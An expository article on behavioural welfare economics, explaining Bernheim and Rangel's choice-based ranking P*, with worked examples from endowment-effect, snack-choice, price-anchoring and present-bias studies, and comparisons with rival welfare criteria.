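# Choice-based and true-preference welfare analysis in behavioural economics

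## When a person's choices conflict

Welfare economists judge whether a tax, a regulation or a market leaves people better or worse off, usually using people's choices as evidence. If a person takes one thing when she could have had another, they count what she took as better for her. Behavioural economics, the study of how people actually decide, has made this evidence harder to interpret by showing that people often choose differently from the same options when only the presentation, the timing or some similar circumstance changes. Economists call this context-dependent choice.

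Behavioural welfare economists try to judge a person's welfare even when her choices conflict. One method, which Bernheim and Rangel set out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), ranks one option above another only where the person's choices never conflict. Other economists assume that each person has consistent "true" or latent preferences hidden behind her mistakes, and try to recover them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this second method imagines a rational agent inside the person. Both methods modify an older procedure that works very well when choices are consistent.

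### From choices to a ranking

The older procedure begins with a choice correspondence, a rule C that gives the options a person is willing to choose from each available set. If she would take only the apple when offered an apple and a banana, then C({apple, banana}) = {apple}. If she would take either, then C({apple, banana}) = {apple, banana}. Economists then say that x is strictly revealed preferred to y if she would choose only x from {x, y}.

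Welfare economists usually address their advice to a planner, an imagined evaluator such as a government or a doctor who must judge what is better for someone else. The planner needs a ranking of the options, not just a list of the person's past purchases, because he may have to compare two options when neither is her favourite, or decide about a set of options she has never faced. Her pairwise choices give him a ranking only if they are consistent with one another.

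A person's choices fit together if they satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose she is willing to choose x from a set that also contains y. The axiom then requires that she also be willing to choose x whenever she is willing to choose y from a set that contains x.

A worker might choose an apple over a banana and a banana over a Mars bar. Which would she choose if offered all three?

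- She will not take the Mars bar. If she were willing to take it with the banana on the table, then under the axiom she would also have to be willing to take it from the banana and the Mars bar alone, and she isn't.
- She will not take the banana, by the same argument applied to the apple and the banana.
- That leaves the apple, assuming that she takes something.

When she can choose only between the apple and the Mars bar, she takes the apple. If she were willing to take the Mars bar, she would also have to be willing to take it from all three, which the first step ruled out. Her two observed choices and the axiom therefore determine her full ranking, with the apple first, the banana second and the Mars bar last. If the planner has only bananas and Mars bars to hand out, he knows to give her a banana.

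Suppose instead that she takes the apple when the alternative is a banana, but switches to the banana when someone adds a Mars bar to the table. The apple is still available, so no single ranking of the three snacks fits both choices. A planner who relies on her choices therefore gets conflicting guidance.

In that example, the set of options changed. Context-dependent choice is more awkward because the choice changes even though the options stay the same.

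### Mugs and snacks

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, randomly divided 77 students into sellers, buyers and choosers. They gave each seller a coffee mug and asked whether she would sell it at each of a series of prices from $0 to $9.25. They asked each buyer whether she would buy a mug at each of those prices. Choosers, who also started without a mug, said at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or that amount in cash.

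Sellers are best compared with choosers, because both leave with either a mug or a sum of money. The median valuation was $7.12 among sellers, $3.12 among choosers and $2.87 among buyers. At a price of $5, the typical seller keeps the mug and the typical chooser takes the money, though both face the same two outcomes. Sellers are no richer than choosers, so wealth can't explain the gap. The usual explanation is that people give more weight to losing a mug than to failing to gain one.

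Each student answered in only one role, so the experiment did not show any individual making conflicting choices. But the roles were assigned at random, so unless the students who liked the mugs most happened to become sellers, many of the same students would have answered differently in the other role. Such a coincidence seems unlikely, since Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 117 students at another university and got medians of $7.00 and $3.50. They also describe an earlier experiment by Knetsch with mugs and bars of Swiss chocolate. In a class that started with mugs, 89 per cent ended with a mug, compared with 10 per cent in a class that started with chocolate and 56 per cent in a class that started with neither and chose between them.

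A second study varied the hour of the decision. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. They promised to return in a week at a stated time of day, and asked each person which snack she would want then. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were crisps, nuts and chocolate bars. Some workers chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry. Half of each group expected the snack after lunch and the other half late in the afternoon, which made four groups of fifty. The percentages in each group who asked for an unhealthy snack were as follows.

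| | Snack due after lunch | Snack due late afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| **Chose after lunch** | 26% | 56% |
| **Chose late afternoon** | 44% | 78% |

(The published head count for the top right-hand cell gives 54 per cent.) The difference between the columns is easy to defend, because people plan to eat something richer at an hour when they expect to be hungry. The difference between the rows is puzzling. Someone who will eat the snack at half past four next week will be about as hungry then whether she orders it at one o'clock or at five, yet workers who were hungry when they ordered chose more chocolate and crisps for the same future time.

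Read and van Leeuwen do not describe randomly assigning workers to groups, so differences between the rows may partly reflect who was in each group. The second half of the study avoids this problem because it follows the same people. A week later the researchers returned at the promised hour and, without mentioning the earlier order, asked each worker what she wanted now. Of the 99 who had ordered fruit, about 70 took an unhealthy snack instead. Of the 101 who had ordered an unhealthy snack, about five switched to fruit. A worker can learn something in a week, such as that she has had a poor lunch, but that kind of information ought to produce switches in both directions, and nearly all of them were from fruit to unhealthy snacks.

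### Which choice is wrong?

Discarding either of two conflicting choices removes the conflict, so the conflict alone gives a planner who wants to correct these people's mistakes no reason to discard one choice rather than the other. Infante and colleagues make this point about the mugs. Hardly anyone would defend "it's already yours" as a good reason to double the value of a mug, but that leaves open whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low, and they doubt that it is even clear what "correct" would mean here. They find the same problem in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people choose inconsistently according to the standard theory of risk.

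Buyers and choosers roughly agree on the mug's value, while sellers differ, but this is no evidence that people judge mugs better when they don't have one. Neither buyers nor choosers have been given a mug, so we would expect them to agree if ownership drives the valuation.

A worker who orders fruit a week ahead but later takes a Mars bar may have been thinking clearly when she ordered and then lost her self-control. Or she may appreciate what a Mars bar is worth only when she is hungry, and have ordered fruit because it was easy to be virtuous in advance. Bernheim and Rangel describe the same problem for choices over time in general, and conclude that the pattern of choices cannot show which explanation is right.

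Some choices are plainly mistakes. Electricity is the same from every supplier, so bills for the same quantity differ only in price. *Irrationality in Consumers' Switching Decisions* (Wilson and Waddams Price, 2005) identified British customers who stayed with their supplier despite large available savings, customers who switched to a cheaper supplier that was not the cheapest, and customers who switched to a more expensive one. *Do consumers switch to the best supplier?* (2010), by the same two economists, examined people who had switched only to save money. As a group, these customers captured less than half of the savings available to them, and at least 17 per cent of switchers ended up worse off.

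Some of these choices are stronger evidence of a mistake than others. The effort of searching could explain why someone misses the best deal. In *Switching Energy Suppliers*, Deller, Giulietti and colleagues (2017) observed over 7,000 consumers in a collective switching exercise and found that non-monetary burdens explain some of the apparent mistakes. A customer may have a good reason to stay with a more expensive supplier, but it is much harder to find one for a customer who goes to the trouble of switching solely to save money and then pays more.

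That customer's choice can be judged a mistake because anyone can rank the tariffs by price without consulting her choices. Infante and colleagues accept that "mistake" is a reasonable word in such cases, but point out that there is no similar ranking for a mug against money or an apple against a Mars bar, where the planner has only the person's own conflicting choices to go on.

Several economists and psychologists, including Daniel Kahneman, have proposed measuring well-being directly, which could supply the missing outside ranking by showing which snack left the worker happier. But reports of happiness also depend on context. An American polling company asked some randomly chosen respondents political questions first, and Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, found that these respondents rated their own lives lower. Deaton estimated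 that the drop was much larger than the effect of even the worst of the financial crisis. Better survey design can reduce this particular distortion. According to the *World Happiness Report 2013* (2013), a transition question that turned respondents' attention back to their personal lives removed over 80 per cent of it.

Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, raises a problem with happiness surveys that careful wording cannot fix. A scale from one to seven has no units, so each respondent must decide what a four means. Suppose people use the midpoint m for their usual state. Someone whose well-being today is u, and who normally expects ū, then reports m + u − ū. If expectations keep pace with circumstances, the average report stays at m however much better or worse life becomes. Flat happiness figures in a country growing richer would therefore be compatible with any effect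 of income on well-being. Happiness data can still be useful evidence, but a planner who wants to use them to overrule a choice must make assumptions about how people report their feelings, and these are no easier to check than assumptions about how people choose.

### Two readings of the standard method

As long as choices satisfied the weak axiom, economists seldom needed to say why choice should guide the planner. Bernheim and Rangel distinguish two answers. On the first, a person has objectives, she is better off when she achieves them, and her choices are evidence of what they are. On the second, choice defines welfare, so saying that the apple is better for her than the banana means only that she would choose the apple. On this view, economists may still write down a utility function, but only to summarise her choices and predict later ones.

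Under either reading, the planner gives the apple to the worker who ranks snacks consistently. For the mug, the choice of reading matters a great deal. An economist who thinks that choices reveal objectives will suspect that at least one of the two valuations misrepresents what the student wants, and needs an account of how the error arose to say which. An economist who defines welfare by choice has no hidden fact to uncover. At $5 the student's choices conflict, so this economist cannot rank the mug and the money. But at $1 the typical student chooses the mug in either role, and at $9 the money. Bernheim and Rangel build their ranking, the unambiguous choice relation P*, from this kind of agreement.

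The search for a person's objectives assumes that the person has coherent ones. Choices may be unable to confirm this, and Bernheim notes that some psychologists doubt it. An economist who starts from choice must instead explain why choices should bind the planner if they aren't evidence of anything further. Bernheim offers three possible reasons: choices are good proxies for well-being, a general policy of deferring to choice improves well-being by promoting better government, or choice carries moral weight of its own.

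Two of those grounds depend on well-being. An economist who defers to choice because it tracks well-being must address cases where it seems to do so badly, which brings him closer to the rival who tries to identify people's objectives. If choice matters in itself, he avoids that problem, but the electricity customer's switch to the more expensive supplier was also a choice, so he must either respect it or find a principled reason to exclude it.

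## How Bernheim and Rangel rank options from choices alone

A student might, like the typical seller and the typical chooser, value a mug at $7.12 if the experimenters had given it to her and at $3.12 if they hadn't. With one mug and one sum of money, we can easily see where her choices agree, but Bernheim and Rangel's definition also has to cover larger sets of options and more complicated conflicts.

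### Separating the options from the circumstances

Bernheim and Rangel describe each decision as a generalised choice situation, written (X, d), where X is the set of available options and d is the ancillary condition. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that the planner treats as irrelevant to the value of the options, such as the time of the decision, the order of a list, or a label that marks one option as the status quo. Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein, who independently developed similar notation, call it a frame.

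For the student, X might be {mug, $5} and d might be her role as seller or chooser. For the Amsterdam office workers, d includes hunger when ordering but not hunger when eating, because the latter affects what the snack will be like.

The choice correspondence now depends on both X and d, so C(X, d) contains the options she is willing to choose from X under condition d. Her choice is context-dependent if C(X, d) changes when only d changes.

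The planner may want to ignore some choices, such as one the chooser made while misunderstanding the options. The choice situations he does consult form the welfare-relevant domain, G. Bernheim and Rangel take G as given when they construct the ranking. They assume only that every finite set of options appears in G under at least one ancillary condition, and that she always chooses something, even if one of the options is to take nothing; they do not assume the weak axiom.

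### The two relations

When choices satisfy the weak axiom, a choice from a pair settles what happens in larger sets, so economists can define revealed preference using pairs alone or using every set, and get the same ranking. Once choices conflict, the two definitions come apart. Bernheim and Rangel extend the one that uses every set:

- x R′ y if, for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y, y ∈ C(X, d) implies x ∈ C(X, d).
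- x P* y if, for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y, y ∉ C(X, d).

x R′ y means that whenever both are available, she is willing to choose y only if she is also willing to choose x. The planner can read it as "x is no worse than y". The stricter unambiguous choice relation, x P* y, means that she never chooses y when x is available, and he can read it as "x is better than y". If someone sometimes accepts either tea or coffee, and otherwise insists on tea, then tea R′ coffee holds but tea P* coffee does not. If her choices satisfy the weak axiom and don't depend on d, both relations reduce to the standard ones.

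Suppose the student's choices from larger sets follow the same two valuations as her choices from pairs. Then the mug ranks above any sum below $3.12, because she takes the mug in either role. Any sum above $7.12 ranks above the mug. For sums in between, she takes the mug as a seller and the money as a chooser, so P* ranks neither above the other.

Two options can be unranked without being equally good. Her choices leave the mug unranked against both $5 and $6. If she valued the mug the same as each sum, she would value $5 and $6 equally, but she takes $6 over $5 in either role.

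### Why P* has no cycles

A planner cannot use a cyclic ranking, because whatever option he chose, another would rank above it. To see whether P* can be cyclic, suppose it ranks a above b, b above c and c above a.

1. Put the three options together in one set, {a, b, c}. This set appears in G under some ancillary condition, because every finite set does.
2. In that situation she chooses something.
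3. She doesn't choose b, because a is available and a P* b. She doesn't choose c, because b is available and b P* c. She doesn't choose a, because c is available and c P* a.

That leaves nothing for her to choose, which contradicts the second step. Whichever of the three options she takes, her choice contradicts one of the rankings in the circle. The same argument works for a circle of any finite length.

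Bernheim and Rangel's Theorem 1 is slightly stronger. It rules out a cycle with even one P* link when all the other links are R′. Suppose that a P* b, b R′ c and c R′ a. When all three are available, she never takes b, because a is there. She would take c only if she were also willing to take b, so she never takes c. By the same reasoning she never takes a, which is impossible because she must take one of the three. A planner who uses P* for "better" and R′ for "no worse" therefore can't approve a series of swaps that includes an improvement and returns to the original option.

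The theorem would fail under a looser definition of "better", such as Bernheim and Rangel's relation P′, which ranks x above y if x R′ y holds but y R′ x does not. Someone might choose only a from {a, b}, only b from {b, c} and only c from {a, c}, but be happy with any of the three when all are available. P′ then ranks a above b, b above c, and c above a. P* leaves all three unranked, because this person is willing to choose each of them when the other two are available.

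### An intransitive ranking that still works

P* has no cycles, but it need not be transitive. Option a can rank above b, and b above c, without a ranking above c. Bernheim and Rangel's Example 1 has three options and no ancillary conditions. The last column lists the options that have nothing in the set ranked above them.

| Options | She chooses | Unbeaten under P* |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | a | a |
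| {b, c} | b | b |
| {a, c} | c | a and c |
| {a, b, c} | a | a |

Option a ranks above b because she does not take b from {a, b} or {a, b, c}. Similarly, b ranks above c because she does not take c from {b, c} or {a, b, c}. Neither a nor c ranks above the other, because she takes c from {a, c} but a from {a, b, c}.

If we leave the three-option set out of the domain, only her choices from pairs remain, and P* puts a above b, b above c and c above a. The earlier proof no longer applies, because it depended on her choosing something from the full set. A planner who has to pick one of the three for her finds each ranked below another. He can solve this by finding out, or reliably predicting, what she would take from all three. More pairwise comparisons alone may not be enough. Salant and Rubinstein proposed a related ranking that uses only choices from pairs, so in this example it would cycle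 even if the planner knew what she took from the full set.

The planner can still maximise without a comparison between a and c, because maximising does not require transitivity. Schenone (2024), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, separates two properties that the weak axiom guarantees together: the person's choices from pairs form a proper preference ranking, and she always chooses its top option. Schenone notes that a planner using P* always has something to choose, because any finite set contains an option with nothing ranked above it. But his choice may differ from hers, since from {a, c} he could give her a when she would have taken c.

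### What counts as optimal

Bernheim and Rangel call an option a weak welfare optimum in a set if nothing else in the set ranks above it under P*. Anything a person chooses from a set, in a situation that belongs to G, is a weak optimum in that set, because she would never have chosen it if something else there ranked above it.

Other relations also have this property, including the useless one that ranks nothing above anything. According to Theorem 2, P* includes every ranking that any of them includes. To see why, suppose another relation ranks x above y and P* doesn't. Then she chooses y in some situation in G where x is available. The other relation ranks x above that choice, so it overrules her choice.

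A planner might also want the converse guarantee, that only options the person chooses from a set count as optimal in it. No relation can guarantee this in Example 1. To do so for each pair, it would have to rank a above b, b above c and c above a, which would leave no optimal option among the three.

Bernheim and Rangel defend this with an example about jam, loosely based on an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper. A shopper can always take nothing. He takes strawberry jam whenever only one other flavour is available, but takes nothing when thirty flavours are available. Strawberry still counts as optimal among the thirty because, for every alternative, including taking nothing, he sometimes chooses strawberry when that alternative is available. Taking nothing is also optimal, because he chose it. If he never takes another flavour when strawberry is available, the other twenty-nine are not optimal.

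The shopper may be best off with no jam, or he may like strawberry best but have found thirty jars overwhelming. His choices fit both explanations, so Bernheim and Rangel keep both options. The result is more permissive than "never overrules a choice" might suggest. If a planner gives the shopper the strawberry jam he has just declined, P* does not rank it below what he chose.

### Agreement among selves

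Economists sometimes model a person with conflicting choices as several selves, each with its own utility function, and call one option better than another only if every self prefers it. Theorem 3 shows that this rule produces the same ranking as P* if every set of options in G appears with every ancillary condition and if, under any one condition d, the person chooses as though maximising a utility function u_d. Then x P* y holds exactly when u_d(x) > u_d(y) for every d.

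If every self prefers x to y, none of them will choose y when x is available. Conversely, if the person never chooses y when x is available, each self must choose x from {x, y}, so each prefers x to y.

The student can fit this description, with one self for each role, and the two selves disagree about $5. A planner doesn't have to believe that the student literally contains two selves. Bernheim points out that two models of the mind may predict the same choices while attributing different preferences to the selves. A rule that combines those preferences could then give different advice depending on the model. P* gives the same advice under both models because it depends only on the choices.

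When the conditions fail, the two approaches can disagree. These conditions fail for an impatient person who makes plans over time, because she can't decide on Tuesday what to consume on Monday. For her, P* leads to a different criterion from the one usually applied to her selves at different times.

### When the conflicts are small

If the student valued the mug at $5.00 in one role and $5.10 in the other, P* would leave only a ten-cent range unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove a general version of this. They consider a sequence of choice patterns that approach maximising a single continuous utility function. In every situation, anything the person might choose lies within some distance of a utility-maximising option, and that distance shrinks towards zero along the sequence. The sets of options that P* ranks above and below any given option then converge to the sets with higher and lower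 utility. Any option that remains optimal in the limit maximises utility.

A similar result holds for compensation. Suppose the planner takes away the student's mug and wants to know how much money would make up for it. If her choices were consistent, there would be one answer, called the compensating variation. Bernheim and Rangel replace it with two figures, $7.12 and $3.12. Any payment above the first is enough, because she takes the money over the mug in either role, and any payment below the second is too little, because she always takes the mug. As the conflict between her choices shrinks, both figures converge to the compensating variation.

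Economists had generally assumed that the standard method is about right for people who are nearly consistent. To check this, they needed a criterion that applies to inconsistent choices, so that they could compare its answer with the standard one. The convergence results provide that comparison, at least for anyone who accepts P* as the right benchmark.

But choices have to be nearly optimal in every situation in G. Suppose one sales pitch could persuade the student to turn down $50 for the mug. If that situation belongs to G, the mug is unranked against every sum from $3.12 to $50, however unlikely she is to hear the pitch, because P* doesn't depend on how often a situation occurs.

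### Unanimity among preferences

P* requires a person's choices to agree, but one could instead require the preferences behind those choices to agree. Green and Hojman (2007), in *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, explain choices as a compromise between conflicting preferences that a person holds at the same time. Many sets of preferences can usually explain the same choices, so Green and Hojman characterise all such sets and use them to calculate bounds on changes in welfare. As Bernheim and Rangel describe the proposal, one option is better than another if all the person's preferences rank it higher.

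Example 1 shows how different the two standards can be. Suppose the person gives 40 per cent of the weight to a preference that ranks the options a, b, c, 30 per cent to one that ranks them b, c, a, and 30 per cent to one that ranks them c, a, b. Each preference's weight counts towards the available option it ranks highest, and she chooses the option with the most weight. Option a beats b by 70 to 30, b beats c by 70 to 30, and c beats a by 60 to 40. With all three available, a wins with 40 per cent. These are the choices in the example.

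The three preferences don't all agree about any pair, so unanimity gives no ranking, whereas P* ranks a above b and b above c. No other set of preferences would agree about a pair either, as long as she always chooses from a pair the option that the greater weight of preferences favours. If all the preferences ranked a above b, then every preference that ranked c above a would also rank c above b. Those preferences have the greater weight, because she chooses c from {a, c}, so she would also have to choose c from {b, c}, but she chooses b. The same reasoning rules out unanimity about the other two pairs.

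The proposals differ even when choices are consistent. Bernheim considers someone who always takes x over y. Green and Hojman would infer that most of the weight favours x but a minority might favour y. That minority preference might matter more to her well-being. They would conclude that x may be unanimously better and y cannot be. Standard welfare economics, like P*, ranks x above y.

Bernheim and Rangel contrast this with their own method, which matches the standard one whenever choices are consistent. Green and Hojman can reasonably reply that a choice may not reveal an objective that was outvoted. That reply assumes that choices are evidence of a person's objectives; if choices instead define welfare, an outvoted preference does not affect it.

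More seriously, choices can do little to test the account. Green and Hojman (2015), in *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions*, study a broad class of rules for combining weighted preferences. Under these rules, moving a chosen option up in some preferences, without reordering the other options, can't stop it from being chosen. Green and Hojman prove that almost any such rule can generate any pattern of choices, given suitable preferences and weights. Limiting the person to two preferences, such as a materialistic and an altruistic one, rules out some patterns, but a planner then needs a reason to think the person has only those two.

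Unanimity also treats a tiny dissenting minority the same as an even split. Baldiga and Green (2010), in *Choice-based Measures of Conflict in Preferences*, measure the size of a disagreement by the probability that two preferences would disagree about the best option in a randomly drawn set. One use they propose is measuring welfare when choices are irrational.

### When P* gives no answer

One objection to P* is that it leaves too many options unranked. It does not rank the mug against any amount of money between $3.12 and $7.12, which is where the planner most needs a ranking. For an impatient person who decides in stages, P* can even fail to rank one plan above another that provides less consumption in every period.

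P* also cannot rank one presentation of a set of options above another when both belong to G. Whatever the person chooses under either presentation, nothing in the set ranks above it, because she chose it from that set. Many policies that behavioural economists recommend, such as a new default, change only the presentation. A planner who relies on P* cannot call such a change an improvement in her welfare unless he first excludes some of her choices.

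In *Choice and individual welfare*, Chambers and Hayashi (2008) study rules that always produce a complete ranking. Their central requirement is that if a rule ranks x above y for each of two sets of choice data, it must also do so for the combined data. With some further conditions, this leads to a scoring system. In a simple version, an option gets points in each situation according to how often the person chooses it there, multiplied by a weight for that situation.

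They illustrate the problem with a gift. A friend chooses x from {x, y}, but y from {x, y, z}. Should you give her y, which she chose from the larger set, or x, which she chose in a direct comparison? The scores depend on the weights, and Chambers and Hayashi acknowledge that any ranking here requires an outside value judgement. At $5, the scoring system ranks the mug above the money if the planner gives more weight to the student's choice as a seller, and below it if he gives more weight to her choice as a chooser. He gets a complete ranking only by deciding which role to trust, which he didn't know at the start.

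Bernheim responds to the objection by accepting the ambiguity. He argues that the planner should follow choices where they give clear guidance and otherwise report that they conflict. Theorem 2 supports this position, because anyone who ranks the mug against $5 has to overrule one of the student's choices, and it is fair to ask which one and why.

This is a good answer if the planner only wants to know what he can infer about her welfare from her choices, but it is less helpful if he has to act. For example, an employer who enrols workers in a pension plan must set some default even if P* ranks no default above another, so he has to choose one on other grounds, such as cost.

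Bernheim and Rangel allow the planner to refine the ranking by removing choice situations from the domain, G. This never eliminates a comparison from P*, and it may add some, because fewer choices have to agree. He may well need to do this, since even a choice made by someone who never noticed the better option can block a comparison while it remains in G. But he must justify each removal, and he can't determine from the student's conflict alone which role's choices to discard.

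## The choice criterion applied to price anchors and impatience

How much P* leaves unranked depends on how a person's choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel work through two kinds of conflict that economists can write as equations. In the first, an irrelevant number changes how much a shopper will pay for a good, but P* still gives the planner useful bounds. In the second, a person treats today differently from every later day, and P* ranks very little unless the planner excludes some of her choices.

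### A price rise for an anchored shopper

Drawing people's attention to a number, or anchor, before a purchase can change what they will pay, even if the number is unrelated to the good. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec studied people whose choices are consistent under any one anchor but change with the anchor. They called this pattern coherent arbitrariness and took it as evidence against inferring preferences from choices. Bernheim and Rangel instead base welfare analysis on the consistent aspects of those choices.

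Suppose a shopper divides her income between a good, z, and everything else, y, measured in dollars. Her choices maximise

U(y, z | d) = y + d·v(z),

where d is the anchor. A higher d makes her willing to pay more for z. Let v′(z) = 10 − z, so that she keeps buying until d(10 − z) equals the price. The anchor is currently d = 1, but in other situations that the planner counts it can be anything from 0.8 to 1.5. At a price of $2 she buys 8 units, and if the price rises to $4 she buys 6.

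How much money would make up for the price rise? Let x be anything she would choose before the rise, and y anything she would choose after it with a payment of m. As with the mug, there are two compensating variations instead of one:

- CV-A is the lowest payment above which y P* x always holds, so that she is clearly better off than before.
- CV-B is the highest payment below which x P* y always holds, so that she is clearly worse off.

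For a shopper like this one, Theorem 5 says that CV-A is m(d) at the highest anchor and CV-B is m(d) at the lowest, where

m(d) = (p₁ − p₀)z₁ + ∫ [d·v′(z) − p₀] dz, with z running from z₁ to z₀.

p₀ and p₁ are the old and new prices, and z₀ and z₁ are the quantities she buys at them. The first term is the extra cost of the 6 units she still buys, which is $12. The second is her loss from giving up the other two units, which were worth 6d to her and used to cost $4, so it equals 6d − 4. The total is m(d) = 8 + 6d.

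CV-B is therefore $12.80 and CV-A is $17. The standard method, applied to her purchases at d = 1, gives $14. That is too little if the planner trusts her choices at d = 1.5, where the two lost units are worth $9 rather than $6. To be sure of compensating her, the planner has to pay more than $17, and to calculate that threshold he needs to know what she would pay for z under the most extreme anchors, not just the current one.

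Any anchor can accompany any budget here, so P* requires agreement among one self per anchor, as in Theorem 3. The difference in utility between two bundles is linear in d, so if the selves at 0.8 and 1.5 both prefer one bundle, all the selves in between do too, and he doesn't have to check them.

These measures don't always add up across a series of changes. Suppose the price rises to $4 and then falls back to $2, with the anchor at 1 throughout. The planner pays her $17 for the rise. When the price falls, he can take back $12.80 and still be sure that she is no worse off than before the fall. She ends up with $4.20 more than she started with, with nothing else changed. Bernheim and Rangel don't see this as a problem, because a planner who wants to compensate someone for several changes should consider them together, and in this case he would pay nothing.

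### Ten units later or six now

Economists often represent impatience with the beta-delta model, in which a person choosing in period 1 maximises

U₁ = u(c₁) + β[δu(c₂) + δ²u(c₃) + …].

Here cₜ is her consumption in period t, δ is an ordinary discount factor that applies to each period of delay, and β, which is less than one, further reduces the weight of everything after the present. If β = 0.8 and δ = 0.9, a unit of utility in period 2 counts for 0.72 in period 1, and a unit in period 3 counts for 0.648. In period 1, she therefore values a unit in period 3 at 0.9 times a unit in period 2. When period 2 arrives, this ratio falls to 0.72, because β still applies to period 3 but no longer to period 2. She may therefore abandon a plan she made in period 1.

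Bernheim and Rangel treat the whole lifetime plan as the option, and the decision tree she uses to reach it as the ancillary condition. The tree specifies what she can decide in each period, including any chance to bind herself in advance. They assume that she correctly predicts her own later choices, and initially count her choices in every possible tree. They also define a second sum, which applies β again for every further period of delay:

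W₁ = u(c₁) + βδu(c₂) + (βδ)²u(c₃) + ….

According to Theorem 4, plan C′ ranks above plan C″ under P* exactly when W₁(C′) > U₁(C″). The theorem sets u(0) = 0, so W₁ is never greater than U₁. The condition therefore compares the less favourable valuation of C′ with the more favourable valuation of C″.

Let u(c) = c, and consider a plan that provides 10 units in period 3 and nothing before. Its U₁ is 6.48 and its W₁ is 5.184. Five units now are worth 5 on both measures, so the plan ranks above them. But it doesn't rank above 6 units now, even though she would choose the plan in period 1 if she could bind herself. The following tree shows why.

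1. In period 1 she can take 6 units at once or wait.
2. If she waits, she can take 7.3 units at once in period 2 or hold out for 10 in period 3.
3. In period 2 the 10 units are worth only 0.72 × 10 = 7.2 to her, so she would take the 7.3.
4. In period 1 she foresees this. The 7.3 units are worth 0.72 × 7.3 = 5.256 to her now, so she takes the 6.

She has now chosen 6 units when the 10 were available, which is enough to prevent P* from ranking the 10 above them.

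No tree could make her take 5 units in the same way. In period 2, an offer must be worth at least 7.2 to her to tempt her away from the 10 units. Viewed from period 1, the worst such offer is 7.2 units consumed in period 2, because she minds a delay from period 2 to period 3 less in period 1 than she will in period 2. Even that offer is worth 0.72 × 7.2 = 5.184 in period 1, which is more than 5. W₁ comes from this reasoning and is the value of a plan to her in period 1 if she expects the worst temptation that could succeed.

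For the same reason, P* can fail to rank a plan above another with less consumption in every period. If the option to take 6 units in period 1 is replaced by an option to commit then to 9 units in period 3, she commits, because the 9 units are worth 5.832 to her and waiting is still worth only 5.256. P* therefore doesn't rank 10 units in period 3 above 9 units in period 3. This would still be true if the larger plan also included a tenth of a unit in each of the first two periods, so that it gave her more in every period. Bernheim suggests that anyone who finds this unacceptable has already decided, perhaps without saying so, that choices in such trees are a poor guide to welfare.

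### Three other standards

Economists usually evaluate beta-delta behaviour by other standards. The long-run criterion discounts using δ alone. Under the multi-self Pareto criterion, one plan is better than another only if the chooser in every period prefers it, and economists usually assume that each chooser ignores past consumption. A third standard could keep P* but count only full-commitment choices, in which the chooser makes all remaining decisions at once. The standards rank 10 units in period 3 against x units in period 1 as follows:

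| Standard | 10 later is better if | x now is better if |
|---|---|---|
| **P*, all choices** | x < 5.184 | x > 6.48 |
| **P*, full-commitment choices only** | x < 6.48 | x > 6.48 |
| **Multi-self Pareto** | x < 6.48 | never |
| **Long-run criterion** | x < 8.1 | x > 8.1 |

The long-run criterion ranks 10 units later above 7 units now, although in period 1 she would choose the 7 even if she could bind herself. Its supporters can point out that she would have chosen the 10 at any earlier date, because β would then have reduced the value of both plans equally. They can therefore argue that the planner should ignore her choice in period 1 as an exception.

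Bernheim and Rangel reply that the result depends on what the planner counts. Most of the dates at which a person could choose favour the long-run criterion, but most of the choices people actually face may concern immediate consumption, which could favour the short-run criterion. Even the rarer choice could be the better one, because a person may judge a need most accurately when she feels it, as with the Amsterdam workers and their snacks.

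A different problem with the multi-self criterion is that it always treats saving everything until the end as optimal, even when β = 1 and the person's choices never conflict. This is because the chooser in the last period is usually assumed to want her earlier selves to have saved everything for her. P* avoids this problem because U₁ and W₁ become identical as β approaches one, and P* then gives the standard ranking.

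### Why P* ranks so little over long periods

W₁ applies β again for each period of delay, so the gap between it and U₁ grows quickly. Suppose that each period is a day, u(c) = c, and β is 0.95, which is a mild bias. P* then ranks $1,000 in thirty days above another payment on the same day only if the other payment is less than about $226. At a delay of a year, it ranks a million dollars above another same-day payment only if that payment is less than one cent. Each extra day adds another chance for temptation to disrupt the plan, and P* takes all of these possible trees into account, whether or not anyone would face them. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the criterion may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement.

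Lengthening the periods would make P* more decisive, but the evidence doesn't support longer periods. *Present Bias Unconstrained* (Maxted, 2023) cites one estimate that people stop treating a reward as immediate after about two hours, and another study in which essentially all the discounting occurs within a week.

Economists who accept the long-run criterion can reach definite conclusions about welfare over long periods. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021) study long contracts with present-biased consumers who wrongly expect to keep to a baseline plan. In each period they instead choose to consume more today and less later, which postpones the reduction to the next period. Their consumption therefore stays smooth until the last period. That period matters less as the contract gets longer, so the welfare loss from present bias approaches zero.

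Maxted estimates the welfare loss from present bias as the permanent consumption tax someone would accept in exchange for complete self-control in future. With β = 0.75, a standard degree of risk aversion and correct foresight, the tax is 2 per cent. Anyone who uses that figure to judge welfare must assume that β reflects a failure of self-control rather than part of what the person values.

### Counting only full-commitment choices

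Bernheim and Rangel recover much of the long-run criterion by removing staged choices, such as the tree with the 7.3 units, from the welfare-relevant domain. They argue that a person who decides everything at once does so from a single, coherent perspective, whereas a staged choice mixes several. They admit that they have no general test of coherence, because any choice is coherent if the planner considers it in isolation.

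Theorem 11 applies when the domain contains only full-commitment choices, for a person who can save and borrow at a fixed interest rate and whose utility has diminishing returns. A plan is then optimal for her exactly when it maximises U₁. If a plan does not maximise U₁, another plan available to her has a higher U₁ and different consumption in period 1, if necessary after a tiny amount is moved into or out of that period. P* ranks this better plan higher because only her period-1 choices compare the two. Her later choices conflict with the plan that maximises U₁, but they come too late to compare plans that differ in period 1.

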